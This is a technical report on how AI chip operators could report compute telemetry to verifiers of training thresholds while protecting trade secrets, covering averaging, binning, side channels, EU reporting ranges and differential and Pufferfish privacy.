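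Some evidence suggests that a new classifier built around the averages would struggle. Rahman and Tajdari calculated the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory) of 286 configurations of AI programs that weren't training. For 101 of them, it was within the range they had found for training. They concluded that a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time. They left other reporting rates to future work, so nobody yet knows how accurate the method would be with one-minute averages.

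### Much faster measurements

Verifiers may not want to rely on counters, since the readings pass through software that the operator controls. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest classified the workloads as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

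They also tested decimation, or reducing the number of readings per second. Cutting the readings by a factor of 256 lowered accuracy only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent, although it dipped to 92.1 per cent at an intermediate rate. The slowest version still had about 38,000 readings a second, so the test doesn't show whether an operator could hide behind much coarser data, such as averages over a second or a minute.

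Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the part of each step in which the chip changes the model's weights. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip draws less current for a moment. Averaging over several steps would blend that dip with the readings around it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe for longer, collecting 23.4 hours of readings from one H200. The detector learned only from the declared work, which was inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, and the detector was in alarm almost the whole time the chip ran non-AI programs. It examined the current in five-second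 windows but calculated its features from about a million readings in each.

Both probe detectors and the second stage of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier do not use the absolute level of the current. Averaging preserves only that level. The probes can't register a steady current or any change slower than 34 cycles a second, so they can't measure total energy. A verifier could use a probe for evidence of training and a daily total for evidence of scale, but neither measurement would provide both.

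An operator that agreed to a probe would also lose most of the privacy gained by averaging its counters, so the probe's raw readings would have to stay on site, with only a conclusion sent to the verifier.

### Summaries that keep more than the mean

An older experiment suggests that Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters are less private than they claim. They call the counters privacy-preserving because the counters contain no model weights, training data or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a run). In the experiment, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected readings from 3,430 training jobs on a university cluster and tried to identify which of 26 neural network architectures each job was training.

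Researchers recorded seven GPU readings, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power, 540 times in about a minute. They reduced the resulting 3,780 numbers to 28: seven variances, which measure how widely each reading varies, and 21 covariances, which measure how far two readings rise and fall together. From those 28 numbers, a random forest identified the job's architecture correctly in 93 per cent of cases when the minute came from the middle of a job, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. Neural networks given all 3,780 numbers did slightly worse, at 92 per cent. Accuracy was lower for the first minute of a job, probably because loading data produces similar readings for every architecture.

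The 93 per cent figure may be too high for new jobs. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, and Tang and colleagues counted each GPU's readings as a separate example, so the test data may have included GPUs from jobs that the classifier had already seen. They also had labelled recordings of all 26 architectures, most of which were small by today's standards. A competitor would have no recordings of an unreleased model, and could at best find that it resembled a familiar one. Their formula for the 28 numbers also doesn't subtract each recording's mean, so some of the accuracy may have come from average levels.

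The experiment nevertheless shows that a minute of readings can be shrunk by a factor of 135 and still reveal the model's identity. In a separate test, the variances of utilisation and power were among the three most useful numbers. An operator who reports averages for privacy should therefore leave out the standard deviations, maximums and correlations that often accompany them.

### Evidence from household electricity meters

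Researchers have studied reporting intervals for longer on home smart meters, whose readings can show what people are doing, than on AI chips. In *Enhancing User Privacy by Preprocessing Distributed Smart Meter Data*, Reinhardt, Englert and Christin (2013) trained a classifier to recognise 35 types of appliance, such as kettles and washing machines, using 1,555 day-long power records of single appliances. The classifier was right 90.5 per cent of the time with one reading a second, and 73.8 per cent of the time when they kept only one reading every 400 seconds.

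Averaging the readings over each interval gave slightly less privacy than keeping only one of them. Reinhardt and colleagues had earlier found that an appliance's average and maximum power were the best clues to its type, and averaging preserves the average. For chips, averaging is still the better choice, because the loss of privacy was small and verifying the scale of training requires the exact total, which can be recovered from the averages.

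Other facts about a household disappear more abruptly. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes a study of software for detecting when appliances switch on and off. The software's success rate fell sharply once the interval between readings became too long relative to the time an appliance stayed on.

Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) tested longer intervals in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*. Using a year of data from 1,589 Austrian households, they tried to predict eight facts about each household, such as whether it owned its home, from a single week of readings. They added up the readings over intervals from 15 minutes to 7 days, which left the week's total unchanged. Accuracy was stable for intervals between 15 minutes and 1 hour, fell between 1 hour and 1 day, and was stable again between 1 day and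 7 days. The size of a home could be predicted even from coarse data, but predicting the use of a swimming pool required fine detail.

If chip readings behave like household meter readings, a small increase in the reporting interval may hide little more unless it makes the interval longer than one of the run's repeating patterns. Going from one-second to one-minute averages hides most training steps. For a run with one-second steps, going from one minute to five would hide little more, because pauses and failures can last longer than five minutes. No interval hides efficiency, because it affects the level of every reading, as the size of a home does.

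### What a daily total can't establish

Daily totals of operations would suit an operator who wants to hide its training steps and most short interruptions. They would also give the verifier an exact figure for scale, if the conversion to operations was correct. But they would provide little evidence that the work was training.

If all the work on a cluster adds up to less than the threshold, no training run within it can exceed the threshold, so the verifier doesn't need to separate training from other work. But a large company's cluster of 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations within months just by serving customers. To count only the training, someone has to classify the work while the detailed readings still exist. The operator's side could do this on site and send the verifier two daily totals, one for training and one for everything else. The verifier would then need a reason to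 trust the classification as well as the totals.

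## Rounding counters into bins

A verifier checking a threshold of 10^26 operations does not need the third digit of a total, but that digit could help a competitor calculate utilisation. Binning removes it by replacing the total with one of several ranges the operator chose in advance. Unlike averaging, binning makes the value of each reading less precise.

### Equal-width and logarithmic bins

With equal-width bins, each spanning *w*, a verifier that takes the midpoint of the reported bin as its estimate is wrong by at most *w*/2. If each bin is 10^24 operations wide, DeepSeek-V3's pre-training total of 3.29 × 10^24 falls in the bin from 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24, so the verifier would estimate 3.5 × 10^24, about 6 per cent too high.

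In logarithmic bins, each bin's upper edge is the same multiple *r* of its lower edge. With *r* = 10, one bin runs from 10^24 to 10^25 and the next from 10^25 to 10^26. The best single estimate of a value in a bin is the lower edge times √*r*, which is off by at most a factor of √*r* in either direction. That factor is 3.2 for *r* = 10 and 1.4 for *r* = 2.

The number of bins limits how much a report can reveal. A report with *K* possible values carries at most log₂(*K*) bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand. A report with two bins, one below a legal threshold and one above it, carries at most one bit, which is enough to check compliance with that threshold.

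| Bins | Number needed for totals of 10^23 to 10^27 | Most that one report can reveal | Worst error near 3 × 10^24 | Worst error near 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, 10^24 | 1,000 | 10 bits | 17% | 0.17% |
| Equal width, 10^26 | 10 | 3.3 bits | Estimate 17 times too high | 17% |
| Logarithmic, factor of 2 | 14 | 3.8 bits | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.4 |
| Logarithmic, factor of 10 | 4 | 2 bits | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 3.2 |

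The European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26 differ by a factor of ten, and the runs that regulators have to sort vary even more in size. Equal-width bins narrow enough to separate the smaller runs reveal the size of the largest ones to within a fraction of a per cent. If the operator widens the bins to protect the largest runs, every small run falls into the bottom bin.

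Logarithmic bins are also well suited to protecting the operator's main secret, its utilisation. If a total is uncertain by a factor of two, so is utilisation, whatever the size of the run. A competitor who knew DeepSeek's exact chip-hours, but only that its total was between 10^24 and 10^25, could narrow its 16-bit utilisation only to between 11 and 100 per cent. With bin edges at 1, 2, 5 and 10 × 10^24, the range would shrink to between 21 and 53 per cent.

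A verifier loses little reliable information when an estimate is rounded into a factor-of-two bin. Under the Commission's 30 per cent margin, two runs whose true totals differ by a factor of 1.9 could already produce the same estimate.

### Runs near an edge

One bin edge has to fall on the legal threshold. If a bin covered 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, the verifier could not tell whether a run in that bin was above or below a threshold of 10^26.

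Even if the bin edge is well placed, measurement error can put a run in the wrong bin. If the estimate can be wrong by 30 per cent, a run whose true total is anywhere between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^26 could land in either bin. A disagreement over whether to count recomputation could determine which one, and the verifier could not tell from the report that the run was close to the edge. The operator and verifier could agree on a separate bin for that range, which would trigger a closer check. The operator would then disclose more detail about the few runs in that bin than about the rest.

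Momentary readings near a bin edge can reveal more than the bin width suggests. Suppose the operator reports power in bins of 100 watts, and a chip's power swings evenly between 650 and 750 watts. Half the reports will fall in the 600s bin and half in the 700s bin. If the average falls by 10 watts, the share in the 700s bin drops from 50 to 40 per cent. A verifier who knew the size of the swing could estimate the average to within about a watt from 2,500 independent reports.

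### How crossings reveal a run's speed

The problem is worse for a running total, because it keeps rising and crosses one bin edge after another. If a run completes 10^24 operations a day, and an hourly report shows which 10^24-operation bin the total has reached, each report alone locates the total only to within a day's work. But when the report moves up a bin, the verifier knows that the total crossed that bin's lower edge in the past hour.

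A verifier who knows when the run began can time it to the thirtieth crossing, which first appears in the report at hour 720. The run therefore took between 719 and 720 hours to complete 30 × 10^24 operations, which fixes its average rate to within 1 part in 720, or 0.14 per cent. If the start time is unknown, the verifier can measure from the first crossing to the thirtieth instead. These are 29 bins and 696 hours apart, give or take up to an hour, so the average rate is again known to within 0.14 per cent.

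Wider bins do little to hide the rate. If the bins were ten times as wide, the total would cross edges only on days 10, 20 and 30, but the last crossing would still fall between hours 719 and 720. With logarithmic bins whose edges are a factor of ten apart, the total would cross 10^24 on day 1 and 10^25 on day 10, and those two crossings alone would give the rate to within about 0.5 per cent.

A single report at the end of the run, with 31 possible bins, carries at most 5 bits. An hourly record can carry up to 176 bits, because it shows in which 30 of the 720 hours the total moved up a bin, and there are about 2^176 ways to choose those hours.

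A verifier who knows the number of chips can divide the rate by that number to learn how fast each chip works, to the same accuracy. The crossings also expose part of the schedule, because a failure that stops the run for four hours delays the next crossing by four hours.

### Fewer reports and shifted edges

The simplest remedy is to report once, after the run has ended. The verifier then can't time when the counter crosses from one bin to the next, and the width of the bin determines what it can learn. If the verifier knows the run's dates, a final report of 30 to 31 × 10^24 operations in the example gives the average rate to within 3.3 per cent, while a factor-of-two bin leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of two.

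A rule that requires prompt notice reveals roughly when a counter crossed one threshold. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations. If the notice arrives 60 days after training began, the run reached the threshold between day 46 and day 60, so the AI Office could calculate the average computing rate to within about 30 per cent.

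The operator can also shift the bin edges by a secret random amount. Shifting all the edges by the same amount hides the total at each crossing, but the edges remain 10^24 operations apart, so the time from the first crossing to the thirtieth gives the rate as precisely as before. Microsoft's scheme for Windows telemetry keeps one random offset for each device, but Microsoft designed it for values that barely change.

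Drawing a new shift for every report is no better, because the errors average out. A straight line fitted through 720 hourly reports would recover the rate to within about 0.18 per cent. Shifting each edge separately, once, by up to one bin width works better. The first and thirtieth edges could then be anywhere from 28 to 30 bin widths apart, which leaves the rate uncertain by about 3.4 per cent either way. The edge at the legal threshold would have to stay fixed, or the verifier would misclassify runs close to it.

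### Rounded clocks in web browsers

Web browsers are an example of rounding that a reader can get around. Any web page can run a script that times its own operations precisely to learn what other pages are doing, because pages share the same hardware and slow each other down. Browser makers responded by rounding the clock that scripts can read. Mozilla rounded Firefox's clock to 20 microseconds in January 2018, after researchers disclosed the Spectre attack on processors. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) notes that most browsers had reduced their clocks' precision by then, which made several published attacks difficult.

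But a script can build its own clock by repeating a simple operation, such as adding one to a number, and counting the repetitions between two events. Naghibijouybari and colleagues cite an attack that timed a user's keystrokes this way.

The script can use the rounded clock to calibrate its count. Suppose it counts to 2,000 between ticks of a 20-microsecond clock. If it starts counting when an event occurs and reaches 500 by the next tick, the event happened 15 microseconds after the previous tick, to within about a hundredth of a microsecond. Mozilla therefore also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a form of shared memory that let one script keep count while another took measurements.

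A verifier who times bin crossings can use a precise clock to get finer readings from a coarse counter. Rounding protects a value only if the reader has no finer measure of the same thing, and a verifier may have several, including measurements of the electricity supply.

### A test of rounding on graphics chips

*Rendered Insecure* is mainly about spying through a shared GPU. Naghibijouybari and colleagues ran a spy program on the same GPU as a victim program. The spy could read performance counters only for its own work, but those counters changed when the victim competed with it for memory and caches (small, fast stores of recently used data).

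In one attack, the victim was training a simple neural network whose input layer had between 64 and 65,536 neurons. The spy ran 100 short programs one after another and read its counters after each. Naghibijouybari and colleagues summarised how each counter varied, including its spread and skew, and trained a classifier on the summaries. The classifier identified the size of the input layer with 88.6 per cent precision (the share of its answers that were correct). This result is narrower than the identification of whole architectures on the university cluster, because the size of the input layer is only one number in a model's design.

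They tested defences on a different attack, in which the spy identified the website a user was visiting from changes in the GPU's free memory. Without a defence, the spy could check the free memory about 16,000 times a second. They limited how often the spy could check, rounded the reported values, and retrained the spy's classifier each time so that it could adapt. The test covered 50 popular websites, so random guessing would have been right 2 per cent of the time.

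| Defence | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|
| At most 2 readings a second | About 40% |
| Memory rounded to 8 megabytes | About 7% |
| Memory rounded to 4 megabytes, with limited readings | Almost 4% |

Rounding was much more effective than slower readings. Most of the websites' memory allocations were 128 kilobytes, so an 8-megabyte bin was 64 times as large as the changes the spy needed to see, and many of those changes never moved free memory into a different bin. This suggests that wide bins could hide small differences in a chip's memory use. The result doesn't carry over to running totals, because a training run's total keeps growing and crosses every bin edge, whereas free memory rises and falls within limits.

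Naghibijouybari and colleagues also measured how fast a cooperating program could signal to the spy by claiming memory for a 1 and leaving it free for a 0. With no limit on readings, the spy received about 4,000 bits a second. This fell to 98 bits a second with a limit of 100 readings a second, and to 2 bits a second with a limit of 2 readings a second. Both limited rates are close to one bit per reading, the most that a reading with two possible values can carry. An operator isn't trying to signal its secrets, so its readings would normally leak less than this.

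The test did not include performance counters or the neural network attack. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) published a longer version of the work, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, but still said only that they expected similar defences to work for those counters.

NVIDIA chose to restrict access to the counters instead of rounding them. Ober (2018) reported in a university press release, *New attacks on graphics processors endanger user privacy*, that the company planned a patch to let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. NVIDIA released the patch in February 2019. The security news site Naked Security reported that the flaw scored 2.2, or "low", on the standard severity scale, and that users had to change several settings by hand after installing the new driver.

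Administrator-only access has since become the default, as Kambli explains in *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a guide for customers of the AI cloud company Crusoe. *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's support page for the error message that blocked users see, dates the restriction to drivers 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. Since driver R610, Linux administrators have been able to give chosen users access to counters for their own programs, counters for the whole chip, or hardware traces.

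Anyone with permission still sees the same detailed readings as before. The restriction can stop a stranger who rents time on the same chip from seeing them, but it doesn't limit what a verifier sees once the operator has granted access.

### Counters that lose detail as they count

Some counters never store an exact value, so there is none to leak. In 1978 Robert Morris of Bell Labs described one that counts large numbers in very little memory. It stores a small number *c* and, at each event, adds one to it with probability 1/2^*c*. Increments become rarer as *c* grows, so *c* stays close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of events, like a logarithmic bin with random edges. The estimate 2^*c* − 1 is correct on average, but its typical error is about 71 per cent of the true count.

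Random steps would make bin crossings less informative. A simpler counter might register each block of 10^22 operations with a probability of 1 in 100. The 30-day run contains 3,000 blocks, so the counter would register about 30, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A verifier could learn the average rate only to within about 18 per cent, instead of 0.14 per cent. But the total would be just as uncertain, because the verifier would calculate both from the same count.

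Processor designers have tried random steps as a defence against spying. A processor predicts whether a program will take each branch (a fork in its instructions), often using a counter with four values. The counter moves one step towards "taken" when the program takes the branch and one step towards "not taken" when it doesn't, stopping at either end.

An attacker who shares the processor can push the counter to the "taken" end, let the victim run one branch, and count the steps needed to reach the other end. It takes three steps if the victim took the branch and two if it didn't. Four values are enough to reveal the victim's choice because the attacker controls where the counter starts.

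*Synthesizing Probabilistic Saturating Counters with Differentially Private Formal Guarantees* (Chi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a flaw in an earlier defence in which the counter ignores some updates at random. One result of the attack can occur only if the victim did not take the branch, so an attacker who sees that result knows for certain which way the branch went.

Chi and colleagues' own design adds further random moves, so that every result is possible in both cases, with probabilities close enough to satisfy differential privacy. The number epsilon (ε) sets how close they must be. At ε = 1, an attacker who sees one result can guess the branch correctly at most 73 per cent of the time. At ε = 0, the attacker learns nothing, but the processor's branch predictions are wrong half the time. The guarantee covers a single attack on one counter, and they leave repeated attacks to future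 work.

These counters predict branches and don't measure how much work a chip has done, so they couldn't serve as a compute meter. But a compute meter could have the same flaw as the earlier design, in which a counter that usually hides its history can sometimes reveal it completely.

### Ranges in the EU's documentation rules

The European Union already uses bins for facts about AI models, with wider bins for some readers than for others. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, includes a form for reporting several facts at different levels of precision to the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model.

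| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
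| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The form sets minimum numbers of significant figures. The AI Office and national authorities receive the information only on request and must keep it confidential, so the form combines rounding with restricted access.

The eight parameter ranges are roughly logarithmic. The first covers models of up to 500 million parameters and the last covers those above 1 trillion. For most of the ranges in between, the upper edge is two to five times the lower one. Rounding to significant figures instead produces equal-width bins that become ten times wider at each power of ten. Rounding to two figures causes an error of up to 5 per cent in a number that starts with 1.0, but only up to 0.5 per cent in one that starts with 9.9.

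The form gives 10^24 as an example order of magnitude but does not specify how to round. If developers round down, "10^25" means a total between 10^25 and 10^26, which is above the European threshold. If they round to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, it means a total between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, and the threshold is in the middle of the bin.

Rounding each fact separately doesn't stop a reader from combining them. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 111,000 chip-days, which rounds to 1 × 10^5. From that rounded figure and the rounded operation count, 3.3 × 10^24, the AI Office could calculate that 16-bit utilisation was between 25 and 41 per cent.

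National authorities would receive the energy used but not the chip-days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the same training would have used about 3,700 megawatt-hours. An authority could calculate the chip-hours from this figure, assume a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, and estimate the total at between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 operations. This range is much more precise than the order of magnitude the authority is supposed to receive. To prevent this, the form would have to round energy as coarsely as compute.

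The EU's rules on public disclosure protect secrecy more strictly. Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to publish a summary of its training data, using a template that the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms is mandatory. The template, in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), offers three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets, according to the notice.

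Three ranges carry at most 1.6 bits, and the middle one spans a factor of 10,000. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, would fall in the top range, as readers would already expect of a frontier model. Developers need to update the summary at most about twice a year unless new data changes it substantially, so readers have few chances to see when a token count crosses from one range to the next.

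*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement to publish them on 2 August 2026.

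## What differential privacy protects when the secret belongs to one company

How well a bin hides a total depends on what the reader already knows, and a second source can often narrow the range. Differential privacy adds random noise to the report and sets a numerical limit on how much the report can help a reader tell similar records apart. Computer scientists developed it for databases about many people, where each person's record is a separate secret. But an AI developer owns every record in its training log, and the facts it wants to hide, such as its utilisation, affect all of them.

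### The guarantee and the Laplace mechanism

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave the definition in 2006 under the name ε-indistinguishability. A mechanism *M* is any procedure that turns a set of records into a report, usually with some randomness. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring records *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible reports:

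Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*]

If *D* and *D*′ are neighbouring databases, no report can be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other, where e is about 2.718. Dwork and colleagues treated two databases as neighbours if they differ in one row, such as one person's answers to a survey, and left the choice of ε to policy. If a reader initially thinks *D* and *D*′ are equally likely, the report can make the reader at most 52 per cent sure of either one at ε = 0.1, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99 per cent at ε = 5.

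The sensitivity of a figure is the most it can differ between two neighbours. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number to the true figure, choosing *y* with a probability proportional to e^(−|*y*|/*b*), where the noise scale *b* is:

*b* = sensitivity / ε

The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its size averages *b* and exceeds *t* times *b* with probability e^(−*t*). The mechanism satisfies the definition because moving the true figure by the full sensitivity changes the probability of any given report by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/*b*), which is e^ε.

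Suppose 640 of a cluster's 1,000 chips are busy at noon, and the operator wants to report that number without revealing whether any particular chip was busy. Neighbouring datasets differ in the state of one chip, so the sensitivity is 1, and at ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2. The operator might report 638.7 or 643.1, and would be off by more than 6 only 5 per cent of the time. A reader who knew the state of the other 999 chips, and thought the last one equally likely to be busy or idle, could become at most 62 per cent sure of its state. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the noise would be the same size and would matter even less.

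### Three choices of neighbour

The choice of neighbours is fairly natural in a survey, where each row is a person, but not in a training log. For example, an operator might want to report a total at ε = 1 from a log with one row for each of the 2.664 million chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

If neighbouring logs differ in one chip-hour, the noise on the number of chip-hours averages one chip-hour. The sensitivity of the operation count is the most operations an H800 could do in an hour, about 7 × 10^18 at its 8-bit peak. That is two millionths of DeepSeek's total, so a competitor could still calculate utilisation to several digits. The noise would hide only whether one chip was working during one hour.

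Even that protection is odd, because each step of a training run waits for the slowest chip. A reader who knows this would not believe a log in which one chip stopped for an hour while the rest kept working. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) raises the same problem for network data, where comparing two cases means little to a reader who knows that the network's constraints rule one of them out.

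Neighbours could instead be any two logs. The operator and verifier would have to agree on a maximum total, say 10^27 operations. The sensitivity is then 10^27, and so is the average noise, which is about 300 times DeepSeek's total. A different mechanism wouldn't help, because this definition requires runs of 10^24 and 10^27 operations to produce nearly the same reports, and the verifier needs to tell them apart. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove in *Pufferfish* that a publisher who makes no assumptions about the data ends up with this requirement, and they describe the result as "a total lack of utility".

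A third option is to treat two logs as neighbours if they have the same total but come from different architectures. The log of a model with twice DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and half its training tokens would be a neighbour of DeepSeek's own. Neighbours always have the same total, so its sensitivity is zero, and the operator can release it without noise and still satisfy differential privacy at any ε. Other counters, such as memory use, would still need noise.

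But the guarantee applies only to logs that share a total. A competitor who knows that DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours will compare logs that have that many chip-hours but different utilisations. These logs have different totals, so they aren't neighbours, and the competitor can use the exact total to identify the right one.

Government statisticians face a similar choice with data about businesses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages by area and industry, but withholds about 60 per cent of its 3.6 million figures to protect individual employers. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) considers differential privacy as a replacement. Hiding only the presence of one employee would be too weak, because the published figures would reveal a company's workforce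 almost exactly. To hide a whole workplace, the Bureau would have to add enough noise to conceal the 36,000 employees of Disneyland Resort, which would make the regional figures meaningless.

### A secret that affects every record

*Group privacy* is one way to extend the guarantee to larger secrets. If two logs differ in *m* rows, the operator can turn one into the other by changing those rows one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a report by at most e^ε, so *m* changes multiply it by at most e^(*m*ε). A mechanism with ε = 0.1 for one row therefore provides ε = 1 for any ten rows.

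A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training changes every row in the log. With 2.664 million rows at ε = 1 each, the group guarantee has ε = 2.664 million, which gives no protection. To get ε = 1 for the whole log, the operator would need noise averaging 2.664 million chip-hours, as large as the total. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) note in *Attribute Privacy* that group guarantees are meaningful only when the group is small relative to the dataset.

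Small changes in the secret are also hard to hide. If utilisation rose from 35 to 35.35 per cent, the total would grow by 26,640 chip-hours, and noise of one chip-hour, or even a hundred, would not conceal the increase.

Differential privacy deliberately leaves general facts about a dataset exposed. Its usual aim is to let researchers learn about a population without learning about any one member. If a medical database shows that smoking is linked to heart disease, readers will revise their estimate of a smoker's risk, whether or not that smoker is in the database. Dwork and colleagues argue that this should not count as a violation of privacy. Utilisation is the same kind of general fact about a training log, since the other rows would still show it if the operator deleted any one of them, but it is also what the operator wants to keep secret.

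Adding noise to each row doesn't hide the run's utilisation, because the errors cancel when a reader averages the rows. Suppose the operator added independent Laplace noise to every hourly utilisation figure, with a scale as large as the chip's full peak speed. Each row would be useless on its own, but the average over 2.664 million rows would still give the run's utilisation to within about 0.1 percentage points.

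Kifer and Machanavajjhala attribute the failure to correlation between records. They prove that differential privacy limits what a reader can learn about a person to a factor of e^ε if the reader believes the records are independent. Some differentially private mechanisms reveal more if the reader believes the records are correlated. The rows of a training log are strongly correlated because they all reflect the same model, software and number format.

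### Naming the secret and the reader's beliefs

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's alternative, *Pufferfish privacy*, starts from the secret instead of from the rows. The operator specifies a list of possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that a reader should not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions that describe how the data might have arisen. Each distribution *θ* represents what one possible reader believes before seeing the report. A mechanism satisfies the definition if, for every protected pair *s*₁ and *s*₂, every *θ* in the set and every report:

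Pr[report | *s*₁, *θ*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[report | *s*₂, *θ*]

These probabilities include the reader's uncertainty about the data as well as the noise, as *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) points out. If a reader in the set first thought *s*₁ three times as likely as *s*₂, then after seeing a report at ε = 1 the reader would think *s*₁ between 1.1 and 8.2 times as likely.

The operator can reveal one fact and hide a related one by choosing which pairs to protect. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, a hospital could protect the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but not the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". Readers could then learn that Bob is ill but not which disease he has. An operator could likewise protect the pair "utilisation was 30 per cent" and "utilisation was 40 per cent" but not the pair "above 10^26 operations" and "below 10^26 operations".

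The amount of noise the operator needs depends on what it assumes readers know and believe. Suppose one reader knows DeepSeek's chip-hours exactly. For that reader, 30 per cent utilisation means a total of 2.8 × 10^24 operations and 40 per cent means 3.8 × 10^24. To hide the difference at ε = 1, the operator needs Laplace noise averaging 9.5 × 10^23, or 29 per cent of the true total. A second reader doesn't know the chip-hours, and believes that DeepSeek first chose the number of operations and then ran its chips until they were done. This reader expects the same total whatever the utilisation, so the operator could release the exact figure. To protect against both readers, the operator has to add the noise that the first one requires.

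Finding the right amount of noise is rarely this easy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first general method compares the distributions of the answer under every pair of secrets, which usually takes too much computation. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), a later theoretical study, also describes the framework as flexible but hard to work with. Pufferfish guarantees also don't always add up across repeated reports the way differential privacy guarantees do, a problem that *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) addresses.

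Kifer and Machanavajjhala briefly consider business secrets, such as the number of vehicles a shipping company owns. They suggest that a business with *n* records might only need to stop a competitor from estimating a sum more closely than about √*n*, because a competitor who had learned the underlying distribution from similar data could already get that close. For DeepSeek's log, √*n* is about 1,600 chip-hours, or 0.06 per cent of the total, which is far too little to hide utilisation. Their suggestion assumes that the competitor may already know what a typical record looks like, which is what an AI developer needs to protect.

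Zhang and colleagues adapted the Pufferfish framework to secrets of this kind. They treat the data as a table with a record in each row and an attribute in each column. Differential privacy protects a row, whereas their *attribute privacy* protects a fact about a whole column, such as its average. One version of the definition covers the dataset itself, and for a developer it would protect the utilisation of one training run. Another covers the process that produced the dataset, and it would protect the utilisation the developer's software tends to achieve. Knowing that typical utilisation could help a competitor predict the next run.

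In attribute privacy, sensitivity is the largest change in the expected answer when the secret changes, under any of the beliefs in the set. If the answer doesn't depend on the secret, the sensitivity is zero and no noise is needed. Variation already in the data also reduces the amount of noise the mechanism must add. Suppose privacy requires a spread of 10 units, and the answer already has a spread of 6 units among datasets with the same secret. The operator then needs to add noise with a spread of only 8 units, because 6² + 8² = 10².

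This reduction in added noise depends on what the reader doesn't know. If the 6 units come from uncertainty about chip-hours, a reader who knows the chip-hours faces only the 8 units of added noise. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, and their main mechanism requires the answer to follow a bell curve whose width doesn't depend on the secret. The independence assumption suits a sample of hospital patients better than a training log, because the chips in a run speed up and slow down together.

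### Limiting the chance of a correct guess

*Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures privacy more directly, as the probability that the best possible guess lands within a chosen distance of the secret. In one example, which is close to chip telemetry, a cloud company shares performance records from its clusters but wants to hide its mix of server types. The paper assumes that whoever is guessing knows the general form of the data, the mechanism and the prior probability of each possible value.

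Suppose a competitor thinks DeepSeek's utilisation is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. A guess has a 5 per cent chance of being within one percentage point of the truth, because that margin covers two of the 40 points. If the operator then reports utilisation in bins eight points wide, the chance rises to two in eight, or 25 per cent.

Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how narrow the remaining range can be. Guesses spaced two points apart can cover the whole range, so at least one must be within a point of the truth. If no guess has more than a 25 per cent chance of being that close, there must be at least four guesses, so the range must be more than six points wide. The eight-point bins are therefore close to the best the operator could do.

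Their mechanism is a form of binning and needs no randomness. In the cases they analysed, it usually distorted the data at most three times as much as the theoretical minimum. But the result depends heavily on the competitor's prior. If the competitor had good reason to think that most runs in the bin from 32 to 40 per cent were close to 35, a guess of 35 would be right much more than a quarter of the time.

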